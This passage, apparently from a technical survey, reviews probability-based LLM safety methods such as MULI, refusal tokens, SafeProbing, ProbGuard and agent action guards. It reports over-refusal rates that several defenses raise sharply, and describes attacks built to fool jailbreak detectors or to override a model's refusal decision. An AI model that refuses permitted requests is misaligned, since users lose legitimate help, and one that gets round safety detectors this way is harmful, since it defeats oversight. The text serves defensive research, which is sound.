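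Forcing an opening sets its probability to 1 for every prompt, including harmless ones, whereas SafeDecoding changes little when the expert and the original model assign similar probabilities. Yang and colleagues measured over-refusal on XSTest for the eight-token phrase. They didn't report it for "Safety" or the other shorter openings, so how often those cause over-refusal is unknown. The table also includes SafeToken, a method they developed to replace the phrase.

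| Model | Opening | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, jailbreaks | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, 8B | Normal | 37.3% | 50.8% | 5.2% |
| Llama-based, 8B | Eight-token phrase | 10.5% | 29.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama-based, 8B | SafeToken | 2.2% | 23.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen-based, 7B | Normal | 49.2% | 52.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen-based, 7B | Eight-token phrase | 24.6% | 35.8% | 38.0% |
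| Qwen-based, 7B | SafeToken | 4.8% | 24.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Normal | 5.8% | 39.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Eight-token phrase | 0.3% | 18.4% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | SafeToken | 0.0% | 16.4% | 11.2% |

The phrase roughly tripled or quadrupled over-refusal on all three models. Its effect on reasoning was mixed. On a set of math problems, the Llama-based model's score fell from 75.2% to 67.4%, while Qwen3's rose from 79.6% to 82.4%.

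SafeToken is an artificial token that corresponds to no word. Yang and colleagues added it to the vocabulary and used 1,000 examples to train only the roughly 4,000 numbers that represent it inside the model. The software places it just before the model starts to write. The position matters, because with a version trained for the start of the prompt, the Llama-based model gave harmful answers 41.9% of the time, more often than with no intervention.

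SafeToken stopped more harmful answers than the phrase did. Compared with the phrase, it caused less over-refusal on the Llama-based model, about the same on the Qwen-based one and more on Qwen3. With SafeToken, 16% to 25% of jailbreaks still produced harmful answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak can keep the model from recognizing a request as harmful. An opening that turns the model's attention to safety would then do little to help.

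## Detecting harmful requests and answers from probabilities (from 2024)

A detector only computes a score for a gate to use, whereas SafeDecoding changes what the model writes. Since 2024, researchers have built detectors that use the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. The model has to compute these probabilities anyway, and it does so before the user sees any text.

### The probability of a refusal

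A model trained to refuse harmful requests should be more likely to refuse a harmful request than a harmless one, even if it usually answers both. Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, tested this with Llama 2. They had the model answer each prompt 100 times and counted the answers that began with a typical refusal phrase:

probability of refusal = number of refusals / 100.

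If 30 of the 100 answers are refusals, a threshold of 0.2 flags the prompt, although the model complies 70% of the time.

On 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, the best threshold classified 80.5% of prompts correctly. But every threshold that caught any toxic prompts also flagged at least two harmless ones, probably because the model almost always refuses a few harmless prompts. If the true probability of refusal is 0.99, there is a 37% chance that all 100 answers will be refusals, which gives the prompt the highest possible score. Generating 100 answers to check one request also takes far too much computation.

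Hu and colleagues replaced the 100 answers with a single number, the first-token logit of a word such as "Sorry", "Cannot" or "I". The logit of "Sorry" and the probability of refusal fell on the same side of their medians for 86% of the prompts. The logit has no sampling error, so it still works at low false-positive rates. With one false alarm allowed per 100 harmless prompts, the logit of "I" detected 31% of the toxic prompts, compared with 13% for "Cannot" and 9% for "Sorry".

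The best word to check depends on the model. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that Qwen2.5 7B opened 87 of 91 refusals with "I'm sorry, but I", where "sorry" is the third token.

### MULI

Hu and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to choose the tokens. Their method, MULI (Moderation Using LLM Introspection), works as follows:

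1. For every token i in the vocabulary, take its probability pᵢ as the first token of the answer and compute the log-odds, ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)].
2. Subtract that token's average log-odds in the training data and divide by the standard deviation. Call the result sᵢ.
3. Compute the score b + Σ wᵢsᵢ, where b and the weights wᵢ come from training.
4. Flag the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

Training minimizes

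−average of [y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)] + λ Σ |wᵢ|,

where y is 1 for a toxic prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and q = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) is the predicted probability that the prompt is toxic. The last term penalizes large weights and pushes most of them to almost zero, which makes this a sparse logistic regression.

The log-odds are essential because much of the information is in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. If the probability of "Cannot" rises from 0.000001 to 0.0001, it changes by only about 0.0001, but its log-odds rise by 4.6. A version of MULI trained on plain probabilities caught 0.3% of toxic prompts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

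The training data were 5,082 prompts from ToxicChat, 384 of them toxic. The table shows the share of toxic prompts each detector caught in a separate test set, at three false-positive rates.

| Detector | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MULI on Llama 2 7B | 98.3% | 81.2% | 42.5% |
| Logit of "Cannot" alone | 70.7% | 34.0% | 8.3% |
| Llama Guard | 90.9% | 49.7% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 86.2% | 39.0% | 6.1% |

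The test set had 4,721 harmless prompts, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows only four false alarms. A few unusual prompts therefore determine the threshold, which makes the figures in the last column less certain than those in the first two.

After training, "Cannot" and "Unable" had some of the largest weights in MULI, but the weight of "Sorry" was close to zero, so MULI doesn't simply detect apologies. It caught 9.4% of toxic prompts at the 0.1% rate even when using probabilities from GPT-2, which never had refusal training. Some of the useful information must therefore reflect the prompt's topic or style instead of a tendency to refuse. Refusal training still helps a great deal, and MULI worked better with models that are more resistant to jailbreaks. It caught 28.7% with Llama 3 8B and 18.2% with a compressed version of Llama 2 7B.

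The detector's performance also depends on its training data. On prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations, MULI caught 66.9% at the 0.1% rate when trained on similar prompts, but 31.3% when trained on ToxicChat. OpenAI's service caught 63.7% of the same prompts. MULI's errors were mostly borderline cases. It gave a high score to a harmless request for flirtatious lines and a low score to a long text containing one crude insult.

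### When harmful requests are rare

About 7% of the ToxicChat test prompts are toxic. In many services the share is much lower, which changes what an alarm means. If π is the share of requests that are toxic, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

πT / [πT + (1 − π)F].

Suppose that a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are toxic, and that the rates from ToxicChat still apply:

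| Detector and false-positive rate | Toxic requests caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MULI, 1% | 812 | 9,990 | 8% |
| MULI, 0.1% | 425 | 999 | 30% |
| Llama Guard, 0.1% | 53 | 999 | 5% |

At the 0.1% rate, MULI catches about 425 toxic requests, misses 575 and raises 999 false alarms. In the ToxicChat test, the same threshold produced 154 correct alarms and at most four false ones, so at least 97% of alarms were correct. Only the share of toxic requests differs between the two cases.

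A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but it is hard to measure by how much. MULI caught 24% of the toxic test prompts with no false alarms on the 4,721 harmless ones. But a test of that size would still show no false alarms about 6% of the time if the true false-positive rate were 0.06%. With that false-positive rate, a million requests, 1,000 of them toxic, would produce about 600 false alarms and 240 correct ones.

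Refusing every flagged request would block more than two legitimate requests for each toxic one. It would be better to use such a detector to choose which requests get a slower, more accurate check. Only about 1,424 requests in the million would need one. If the second check kept 90% of the correct alarms and cleared 95% of the false ones, about 382 correct alarms and 50 false ones would remain. The 575 toxic requests that MULI missed would still get through.

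### Turning a guard model's verdict into a score

Guard models, such as Qwen3Guard, are language models trained as safety classifiers. *TWGuard* (2026) explains that Llama Guard gives its verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", in its first token. The verdict alone gives developers one fixed threshold, but they can use the token probabilities behind it as a score and set their own threshold.

OpenGuardrails, a guard model that covers 119 languages, has this adjustment built in. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, compute the score from the logits of the two words:

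p_unsafe = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)].

The software flags the text if this score is at least τ, a threshold that can differ for each request. Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "safe" and 1.4 for "unsafe". The guard would write "safe", but p_unsafe is 0.35, so the software would flag the text at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5 or 0.7. A children's service could use 0.3 and a crime writer's tool 0.7, without retraining the guard.

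The verdict's position in the output also matters. Qwen3Guard begins its output with "Safety:", so its first token is the same for every text. Wang and Li conclude that developers can't use token probabilities to adjust its sensitivity and can only choose between its strict and loose modes. But this limit seems avoidable, because software could read the probabilities right after "Safety:", where the model chooses the verdict.

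A guard's score can't be read as the chance that a request is harmful, because that chance also depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose half of the texts used to calibrate the guard are harmful, and 90% of those that score 0.9 are harmful. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful in use, the odds that a request with the same score is harmful fall from 9:1 to about 9:999, or less than 1%. With a threshold chosen on balanced test data, far more of the flagged requests can therefore be false alarms than expected.

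*FlexGuard* (2026) is a guard that outputs a risk score from 0 to 100. Developers can use a preset threshold of 20, 40 or 60 for strict, moderate or loose enforcement, or search for the threshold with the highest F1 score on labeled examples. The search works best if harmful requests are as common in the examples as in the service.

Guard models have improved since Hu and colleagues tested Llama Guard. Wang and Li report F1 scores on ToxicChat of 53.8 for Llama Guard 3, 79.1 for OpenGuardrails and 82.8 for the loose mode of Qwen3Guard 8B. MULI's large lead over the original Llama Guard may not hold against these models, but these scores can't confirm that because F1 doesn't measure how many toxic prompts a guard catches at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

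### When the first token disagrees with the answer

First-token probabilities can fail to predict the answer a model goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of reading a model's choice in multiple-choice questions. The first takes the option letter with the highest first-token probability, and the second reads the written answer. For the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the two disagreed on up to 66.2% of questions from opinion surveys and 51.4% of questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. For the 70-billion-parameter version, they disagreed on 13.2% of MMLU questions.

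Suppose the first token is "Sure" with probability 0.90, "C" with 0.04 and "A" with 0.02. Comparing only the letters gives C, but the model will most likely write "Sure" and may then choose A. Refusals caused many of the mismatches on the surveys. The letter probabilities are also easy to influence. When the prompt contained a sample question with "C" as its answer, C was the most probable letter about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2, while its written answers were spread more evenly. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt and also cautions against relying on first-token probabilities alone.

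A similar problem affects refusals. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) compared harmful prompts that a model refused with jailbreak versions that succeeded. In about 10% of cases, the refusal and the harmful answer began with the same word.

These results are a strong argument against treating one token's probability as a forecast of the answer, but they matter less for MULI, which predicts whether the request is toxic, not what the model will write. Even when two answers both begin with "I", the probabilities of thousands of other tokens can differ, and MULI learns from those differences. Its accuracy on new prompts is direct evidence that they help identify toxic requests.

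A trained detector is still sensitive to the wording of prompts. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector that wrongly flagged 11.8% of harmless prompts on Vicuna. When they added an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here is", the rate fell to 0.5%. One sentence can therefore change the scores a lot, and they did not test whether the same sentence would hide an attack. Developers should test the detector again whenever they change the model or its standing instructions.

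### Newer models and unfamiliar prompts

In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) tested whether first-token probabilities can identify refusals early enough to avoid generating them in full. Their classifier compares a chat's first-token distribution with those of about 3,000 labeled chats and takes a majority vote among the three most similar. It identified refusals with an F1 score of 98.7 for GPT-4o and 99.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, although these models' interfaces provide probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens.

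For reasoning models, Kainan and Zychlinski inserted an empty reasoning section so that the next token would begin the answer instead of the reasoning, which starts with an uninformative "Okay". The F1 score was 99.9 for both Phi-4 Reasoning Plus and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. However, this procedure measures how the model would answer without reasoning, which may differ from its normal behavior.

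The test was also easy. Its labels were based on each chat's source rather than on what the model wrote, and the chats labeled as refusals came from a collection of openly harmful requests with no jailbreaks. Some harmless requests looked like refusals too. "Translate the sentence below into Japanese", with no sentence attached, was close to the refusals because the model couldn't do the task. A request for a cake recipe moved toward them when the model had instructions not to give one. A high probability of refusal can therefore mean that a request is impossible or against the model's instructions, rather than harmful.

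Candogan and colleagues built a detector for a harder task, recognizing successful jailbreaks. It uses the log-probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions, or 250 numbers per prompt. For OpenAI's models, which provided log-probabilities for only five tokens per position, it uses 25 positions instead.

| Model | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
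| Llama 2 7B | 99.8% | Under 0.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 93.7% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4 | 85.0% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.2% | 13.3% |

Only the Llama 2 result comes close to what a large service needs. At GPT-4's rates, a million requests that included 1,000 jailbreaks would produce 850 correct alarms and about 95,000 false ones.

Detection was even less reliable on unfamiliar prompts. When the only attacks in its training data added a string of odd characters to a request, the Vicuna detector caught 98% of new attacks of this type but none that wrapped the request in a long, readable text. Training only on the readable attacks produced the reverse pattern. The detector also flagged 67.6% of harmless programming prompts when it had seen none in training, and 8.6% after Candogan and colleagues added 200 of them to the training data. For a trained detector, these failures are more serious than the mismatch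 between first tokens and written answers.

### Attacks aimed at the detector

An attacker who knows about a detector can try to fool it and the model at the same time. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, tested this on a detector that uses only the probability of the most likely first token. They had noticed that jailbreaks tend to make Llama 2 less confident about how to begin its answer. For one type of attack, this confidence score had an AUROC of 0.89 on Llama 2 7B but only 0.17 on Vicuna 7B, which the attack made more confident than harmless prompts did.

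To reduce this problem, they put a sentence such as "You are a good Assistant." before each prompt and adjusted the temperature, which raised the AUROC on Vicuna to 0.80. They then designed an attack with full access to Vicuna and the detector, which lowered the AUROC to 0.48, about the same as guessing. When they prepared the attack on a different model, the AUROC stayed at about 0.89. Keeping the model's weights private therefore gives some protection.

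Candogan and colleagues had a more encouraging result on Llama 2 when they changed an automated attack so that it also optimized for a first-token distribution close to the average for harmless prompts. The original attack usually succeeded within 20 to 300 steps, but the modified one never succeeded within 500. They suggest that the attack's two goals conflict. An attack that targets the detector's own score might do better, because a prompt only has to fall on the harmless side of the detector's boundary, which is easier than matching the average harmless prompt. Hu and colleagues did not test MULI against attacks designed to defeat it.

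### Estimating the risk of an unfinished answer

Checking the request can't show whether the model will refuse or comply. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the first few next-token distributions of the answer to estimate the probability that the finished answer will be unsafe, which is 1 minus the value function.

Each training example starts with an answer cut off after 5 to 15 tokens. The model completes it 16 times, and a classifier judges whether each completion is safe. The training target is the fraction judged unsafe, so 4 unsafe completions out of 16 give a target of 0.25. A guard model based on Qwen3 8B then learns to predict this fraction from the prompt and the next-token distributions.

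The guard and the protected model may have different vocabularies, so ProbGuard looks up the guard's own vector for each of the protected model's 50 most likely tokens and averages the vectors, weighted by probability. If the candidates are "Sure" with 0.8 and "Sorry" with 0.2, the guard receives a mixture of the two, whereas an ordinary guard would receive only the token that the model picked. One guard can therefore check several models without access to their hidden states.

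ProbGuard had the best-calibrated scores in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. For Qwen3 8B on one dataset, its expected calibration error was 0.025, compared with 0.098 for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard. The comparison favors ProbGuard because most of the other methods were trained to classify text, not to predict how often continuations turn out to be harmful.

Stopping answers after the first ten next-token distributions kept the success rate of six kinds of jailbreak at or below 1%. Those tests used only harmful prompts, so they don't show how many harmless answers the same threshold would cut off. ProbGuard also requires running an 8-billion-parameter guard model, unlike MULI, which adds almost no computation.

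### SafeProbing

Models that have given in to a jailbreak sometimes end a harmful answer with a warning that the content is illegal. Zhao and colleagues used this habit to build SafeProbing (January 2026), which checks during the answer how likely such a warning would be:

1. The original model writes the answer as usual.
2. At a random 20% of steps, the software appends "Note that this is" to a separate copy of the conversation.
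3. A tuned copy of the model computes the probabilities of the tokens in "illegal and unethical" as the next words.
4. If the average negative log-probability of these tokens is below 2.0, the software stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal.

A value of 2.0 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of e⁻², or about 0.14, per token. The user sees the added phrase only if the original model writes it.

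The timing of the check is important. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a guide to identity theft that ends with reassuring advice about prevention:

| Point in the answer | Average negative log-probability | Geometric mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 4.37 | 0.01 |
| Advice on collecting personal data | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Advice on finding stolen data | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Closing remarks on prevention | 5.29 | 0.005 |

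A single check at the end would miss this answer. On Qwen2.5 7B, checking only finished answers stopped 28.8% of one type of jailbreak, barely more than the 26.7% with no defense. Checking 5% of the steps stopped 93.1%.

The table shows average defense success in the test of seven jailbreaks in which SafeDecoding did poorly.

| Model | No defense | Model judges its own finished answer | SafeProbing |
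|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.0% | 80.1% | 95.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.3% | 93.6% | 98.2% |

On Mistral, SafeProbing was less than five percentage points better than asking the model whether its finished answer was harmful. But SafeProbing can stop an answer before it is finished. It refused 18 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts on Qwen2.5 and 11 on Mistral, and hardly changed the quality of ordinary answers. Answers took 1.48 times as long when it checked 20% of the steps, and 1.12 times as long when it checked 5%.

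Making the tuned copy requires access to the model's weights, which is a practical drawback. The copy was trained on about 1,000 examples to give the full warning a high probability after harmful answers and a low one after harmless answers. The original model can do the scoring instead, but less well. Across three kinds of jailbreak, using the original model lowered the defense's average success rate from 93.1% to 90.3% on Qwen2.5 and from 97.8% to 87.4% on Mistral. The defense also refused more harmless prompts on both models.

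The method also depends on the exact wording of the warning, because a phrase's probability reflects its wording as well as its meaning, as with the different names for the United States. After one type of jailbreak, the untuned Qwen2.5 gave "illegal and unethical" an average negative log-probability of 0.58, compared with 2.28 for "against the law" and 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful". With the last phrase and a threshold of 2.0, SafeProbing would have missed more than 90% of these harmful answers.

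Repeated checks can also add up to a high rate of false alarms. A 500-token answer has about 100 checks, so if each has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, up to 1% of harmless answers of that length would end early. Zhao and colleagues report refusals on a small set of deliberately difficult prompts, too few to estimate this rate for everyday use.

In a smaller test on three other models, SafeProbing stopped at least 92% of three kinds of jailbreak. It stopped fewer of a fourth kind, which disguises the harmful request and has the model reconstruct it: 75% on Llama 3.1 8B, 69% on Qwen3 8B and 61% on GLM-4 9B. None of these attacks was designed to defeat SafeProbing.

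## Special tokens whose probability decides a refusal (from late 2024)

Ordinary words are hard to use as signals of refusal. "I" can begin a refusal or an answer, the probability of refusing is split between words like "Sorry" and "Cannot", and many reasoning models begin with "Okay" whether they refuse or answer. Kainan and Zychlinski describe a common workaround: adding up the first-token probabilities of a hand-made list of refusal words, which misses any wording that isn't on the list. In December 2024, Jain and others proposed training the model to begin its answers with a token that has no other use, so that the token's probability has only one meaning.

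### One token for refusing and one for responding

The method adds a refuse token and a respond token to the vocabulary. In the training data, every refusal begins with the refuse token and every other answer begins with the respond token. At run time, the software starts the answer with the refuse token if that token's probability is above a threshold, and with the respond token otherwise. The model then writes the rest.

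The idea of a refusal token comes from control codes, which are labels at the start of a text. CTRL, a Salesforce model from 2019, wrote in a style set by a code such as "Reviews", and the guide model in GeDi used codes for toxic and non-toxic text. A person or program chooses a control code, but the model also predicts a refusal token, so software can read the token's probability.

As in pretraining, the loss pushes p toward the observed frequency, which here is the frequency of refusals. If the model can't tell a group of training prompts apart and 30% of them receive refusals, p will be about 0.3 for each of them. The model would then refuse all of these prompts at a threshold of 0.2 and none at a threshold of 0.5.

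Changing the threshold T has the same effect as adding a bias b to the refuse token's logit and decoding greedily. The bias makes the refuse token the more likely of the two tokens when p > 1/(1 + e^b), so a bias of ln 4 (about 1.39) is equivalent to T = 0.2.

The developer has to train the model once, which requires its weights or a fine-tuning service, but can then change T without retraining. Kainan and Zychlinski point out that one pass per prompt is enough to compare thresholds, because the developer can record p for every test prompt and count how many values exceed each T. This count may differ from the number of actual refusals. The refuse token makes a refusal likely because the two always occur together in training, but the model may still continue with something else.

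Jain and others tested the method with Llama 3 8B on CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out. The test has 1,000 requests that should be refused and 379 similar ones that should be answered. Lowering the threshold T can add refusals in both groups but can't remove any. In an invented example, a threshold of 0.5 might refuse 850 of the 1,000 and 15 of the 379, and a threshold of 0.2 might refuse 920 and 45. Correct refusals would rise from 85% to 92%, and false ones from 4% to 12%. With only 379 prompts, a measured rate of 4% is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 6%.

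To get more correct refusals without more false ones, the refuse token's probability has to better separate prompts the model should refuse from those it should answer, and this depends on the training data. If every training request that mentions poison ends in a refusal, the model can lower its loss by giving the token a high probability whenever poison comes up. A question about which houseplants are poisonous to cats would then score as high as a request to poison someone, and no threshold could separate them. Borderline harmless examples in the training data discourage this, because the model incurs a large loss each time it gives the token a high probability for one of them.

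### Five reasons to refuse

A second version replaces the single refuse token with five, one for each of CoCoNot's categories. One category is safety. The other four are humanizing requests, which treat the model as a person with feelings or experiences; indeterminate requests, which have no settled answer; incomplete requests, which lack necessary information or rest on a false assumption; and unsupported requests, which ask for something the model can't do.

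There are two ways to apply a threshold T. The first is to refuse if the probability of any category the developer has selected exceeds T. The second is to add up the probabilities of all five categories, refuse if the sum exceeds T, and begin the refusal with the most probable category. The example below uses invented probabilities for the prompt "You know my neighbor well by now, so which medication makes him so tired?"

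| First token | Probability | After banning the safety token |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Safety | 0.25 | 0 |
| Incomplete | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Humanizing | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Indeterminate | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Unsupported | 0.05 | 0.07 |

With T = 0.3, the model answers the question under the first rule, because no single category reaches 0.3, but refuses under the second, because the five probabilities add up to 0.60. The second rule is better at catching prompts that are objectionable for several reasons at once. The first rule lets a developer treat the reasons differently. For example, selecting only the safety category and setting T to 0.2 would make the model refuse this prompt but not one that is merely incomplete.

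Suppressing a category doesn't necessarily turn its refusals into answers. If the developer bans the safety token, softmax shares its probability among the remaining tokens, as the last column shows. The refusal total is still 0.47, so the sum rule still refuses, but with the incomplete token. The model might then ask for more details about the neighbor. Leaving safety out of the selected categories without changing its logit avoids this, because the other probabilities stay the same.

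How separately a model represents the categories probably depends on whether it was trained with category tokens. *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (2026) found a distinct direction for each category in the hidden states of a version of Llama 3 8B trained with these tokens. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) extracted directions for eleven categories from two ordinary chat models. Steering along any of these directions caused refusals about equally well, and the main difference was in how the refusals were phrased.

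### Tokens inside or after the answer

A token at the start of an answer can't reflect what the model writes later. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a warning token at any point in a harmful answer. They inserted the token at random positions in harmful examples, usually near the start, and trained the model to raise the token's probability at the positions leading up to the insertion. Two KL penalties kept the model's predictions close to the original model's after the warning token and in harmless conversations.

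The software flags the answer as soon as the token's probability passes a threshold, without waiting for the model to draw the token. The threshold was 0.001 for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5 and 0.01 for a Mistral model. The token's probability is not the probability that the answer is harmful. It is useful only for ranking answers, and each model needs its own threshold.

On 159 harmful test prompts, refusals and flags together stopped nearly all attacks that wrote the opening of the answer or sampled up to 16 answers. Xhonneux and colleagues also trained a version with the warning token fixed at the first position, and it did equally well against these attacks. The flexible position was clearly better in only one test, in which an attacker fine-tuned the model on about 100 harmful examples and the defender then added the warning-token training back. The fixed version also marked harmful answers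 instead of refusals, so the comparison is weak evidence about the method of Jain and others. Attacks with full access to the model's internals got past the warning token on Mistral and Phi-3.5, though a user with that access could ignore the flag anyway.

Similar tokens exist for factual errors. *I Don't Know* (2024) trained models to shift probability to an "I don't know" token whenever they would otherwise predict a wrong word. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) placed such a token after the answer. It sampled five answers to each training question from Llama 3.2 3B and added the token to the training answer if all five were wrong. Adding the token worked better than replacing the whole answer with it. The developer can also switch the token off to get ordinary answers.

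On HaluEval, a set of general knowledge questions, 92% of the answers with the token were wrong. But about 70% of all answers were wrong, so flagging answers at random would have been right about 70% of the time. The published rates imply that the token marked about 56% of wrong answers on HaluEval and about 22% on SciQ, a set of science questions. It marked 11% of correct answers on HaluEval and 4% on SciQ. Unlike a refusal token, it appears too late to save the computation of writing an answer.

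### Execute, ask or refuse

An AI agent acts through software tools, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. Instead of acting or refusing, it can ask the user first. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a separate guard model to choose among executing, asking and refusing each time an agent proposes an action. The guard reads the task, the earlier steps, the proposed action and any notes about the user's preferences. It writes brief reasoning, then one of three new decision tokens, then an explanation and, if needed, a question for the user.

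If the tokens have probabilities p_E for execute, p_A for ask and p_R for refuse, the software applies two rules in order:

1. Refuse if p_R is at least as high as both of the others.
2. Otherwise compute q = p_E/(p_E + p_A). Execute if q is at least τ, and ask if it isn't.

Raising τ makes the agent ask more often, but never changes which actions the guard refuses. These examples use invented probabilities:

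| Execute | Ask | Refuse | q | Decision at τ = 0.38 | Decision at τ = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.59 | Execute | Ask |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | Not used | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.94 | Execute | Execute |

The last row shows a weakness in the rule. The guard gives refusal a probability of 0.48, yet the agent goes ahead without asking, even at the strict threshold, because q does not include p_R. A developer could fix this by having the agent also ask whenever p_R exceeds some lower limit.

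Chen, Hu and Wang trained the guard, which is based on Qwen3.5 4B, on 7,767 actions. About half came from agents working in real business software with artificial data. Two language models labeled the actions according to 14 rules, and the researchers settled disagreements. On 1,436 test actions, the guard made the right decision 91.0% of the time, up from 52.0% before training. It refused 92.7% of the actions it should have refused. It asked about 5.1% of the actions it should have executed, and executed 5.0% of those it should have asked about.

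The best general model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.7%. It had no training on these labels, so the gap partly reflects how well the guard learned one set of rules. On an email service absent from the training data, the guard scored 85.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.8%. That test had only 198 actions, too few to establish a difference of this size.

In one test, each action appeared twice, with and without a note from the user that changed the correct decision, such as standing permission for routine edits. The guard scored 88.4% without the notes and 87.0% with them, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. In a separate test, the guard's accuracy was 87% with clear notes and 81% with contradictory or outdated ones.

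The thresholds show why these probabilities need calibration. The threshold that minimized the sum of the two asking errors was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system. Because the sum weights both errors equally in every service, these values reflect the guard's probabilities and the mix of actions, not the damage a mistake would do, although Chen, Hu and Wang interpret them as riskier services settling at stricter thresholds. On the unfamiliar email service, with the main test's threshold of 0.68, the guard asked about 16.5% of the actions it should have executed, more than three times the rate in the main test. Retraining can also shift the balance between the two errors. In a separate training run of the same design, the guard executed 16.0% of the actions it should have asked about.

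The guard reasons before giving a verdict, so each check adds 1.57 seconds to the agent's 3.75 seconds per step. Llama Guard 3 takes 0.15 seconds but gives only a verdict of safe or unsafe.

### A written decision before the answer

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary words in a fixed position instead of new tokens. It targets jailbreaks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. Before every reply, the model writes one line about the user's intent and one that reads "Decision: COMPLY" or "Decision: REFUSE". The method takes advantage of shallow alignment, in which a few early tokens largely determine what follows.

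Reinforcement learning then trains the decision. The model gets a reward of 1 if it writes a reply and its decision in the last turn matches the known type of the conversation, harmful or benign. A simple program can check both conditions. In a second version, a classifier judges the reply itself, and the model can also choose to redirect the user to something safe. The table shows safe answers averaged over five sets of multi-turn attacks, and separately for the hardest set, which people wrote by hand. The last column shows false refusals on XSTest.

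| Model | Version | Safe, average | Safe, human-written attacks | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Decision format, no training | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained on the decision | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained with a classifier | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% |
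| Qwen3 8B | Decision format, no training | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | Trained on the decision | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Trained with a classifier | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% |

The best competing methods, trained on the same conversations, averaged 86.3% on Llama and 85.7% on Qwen3. Training on the decision doubled false refusals on Llama and more than tripled them on Qwen3, though Ma, Liu and colleagues describe the increase as modest. The choice of harmless examples may be part of the reason. They were ordinary conversations, matched to the attacks in form and length, and adding more of them reduced over-refusal only marginally. That would make sense if the model needs borderline examples instead of more ordinary ones.

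The decision line matters more than the line about intent. When Ma, Liu and colleagues removed the decision line and trained Llama with the classifier, safety fell on all five sets, and on the human-written attacks it fell below the original model's. They also overwrote the decision in 104 attacks. With "REFUSE", even the untrained models gave only safe replies. With "COMPLY", the untrained models' safety fell sharply, but the trained models still gave far more safe replies, contradicting the announced decision.

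The method doesn't apply a threshold to the probability of "REFUSE", and adding one might have little effect. The reward depends only on which decision the model writes, so training pushes the probability toward 0 or 1. Jain and others instead train their refusal tokens with a loss that favors calibrated probabilities. In 1,248 samples of direct harmful requests with varied sampling settings, the trained models switched to "COMPLY" at most 0.2% of the time.

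A model can choose to refuse and still give a harmful answer. When Ma, Liu and colleagues forced models to output "REFUSE" and then inserted the first words of a harmful reply, a handful of tokens removed most of the protection in the untrained models. Training made Llama considerably more resistant to this attack but helped Qwen3 only slightly.

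## Checks on internal states, and who can see the probabilities

A refusal token works because training gives its probability a single meaning. Another approach is to read the hidden states from which the model computes all its probabilities, without adding a token to the vocabulary. The usual tool is a probe, like the one that estimates values in value-filtered decoding.

### What a probe can read

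A probe on the last hidden state has at least as much information as the logits. The logits are z = Wh + b, so a program that has h and the output layer can compute z and then anything that depends on z. For linear scores, the conversion is exact. Adding up the logits with weights a gives

a·z = (Wᵀa)·h + a·b,

which is itself a linear probe on h.

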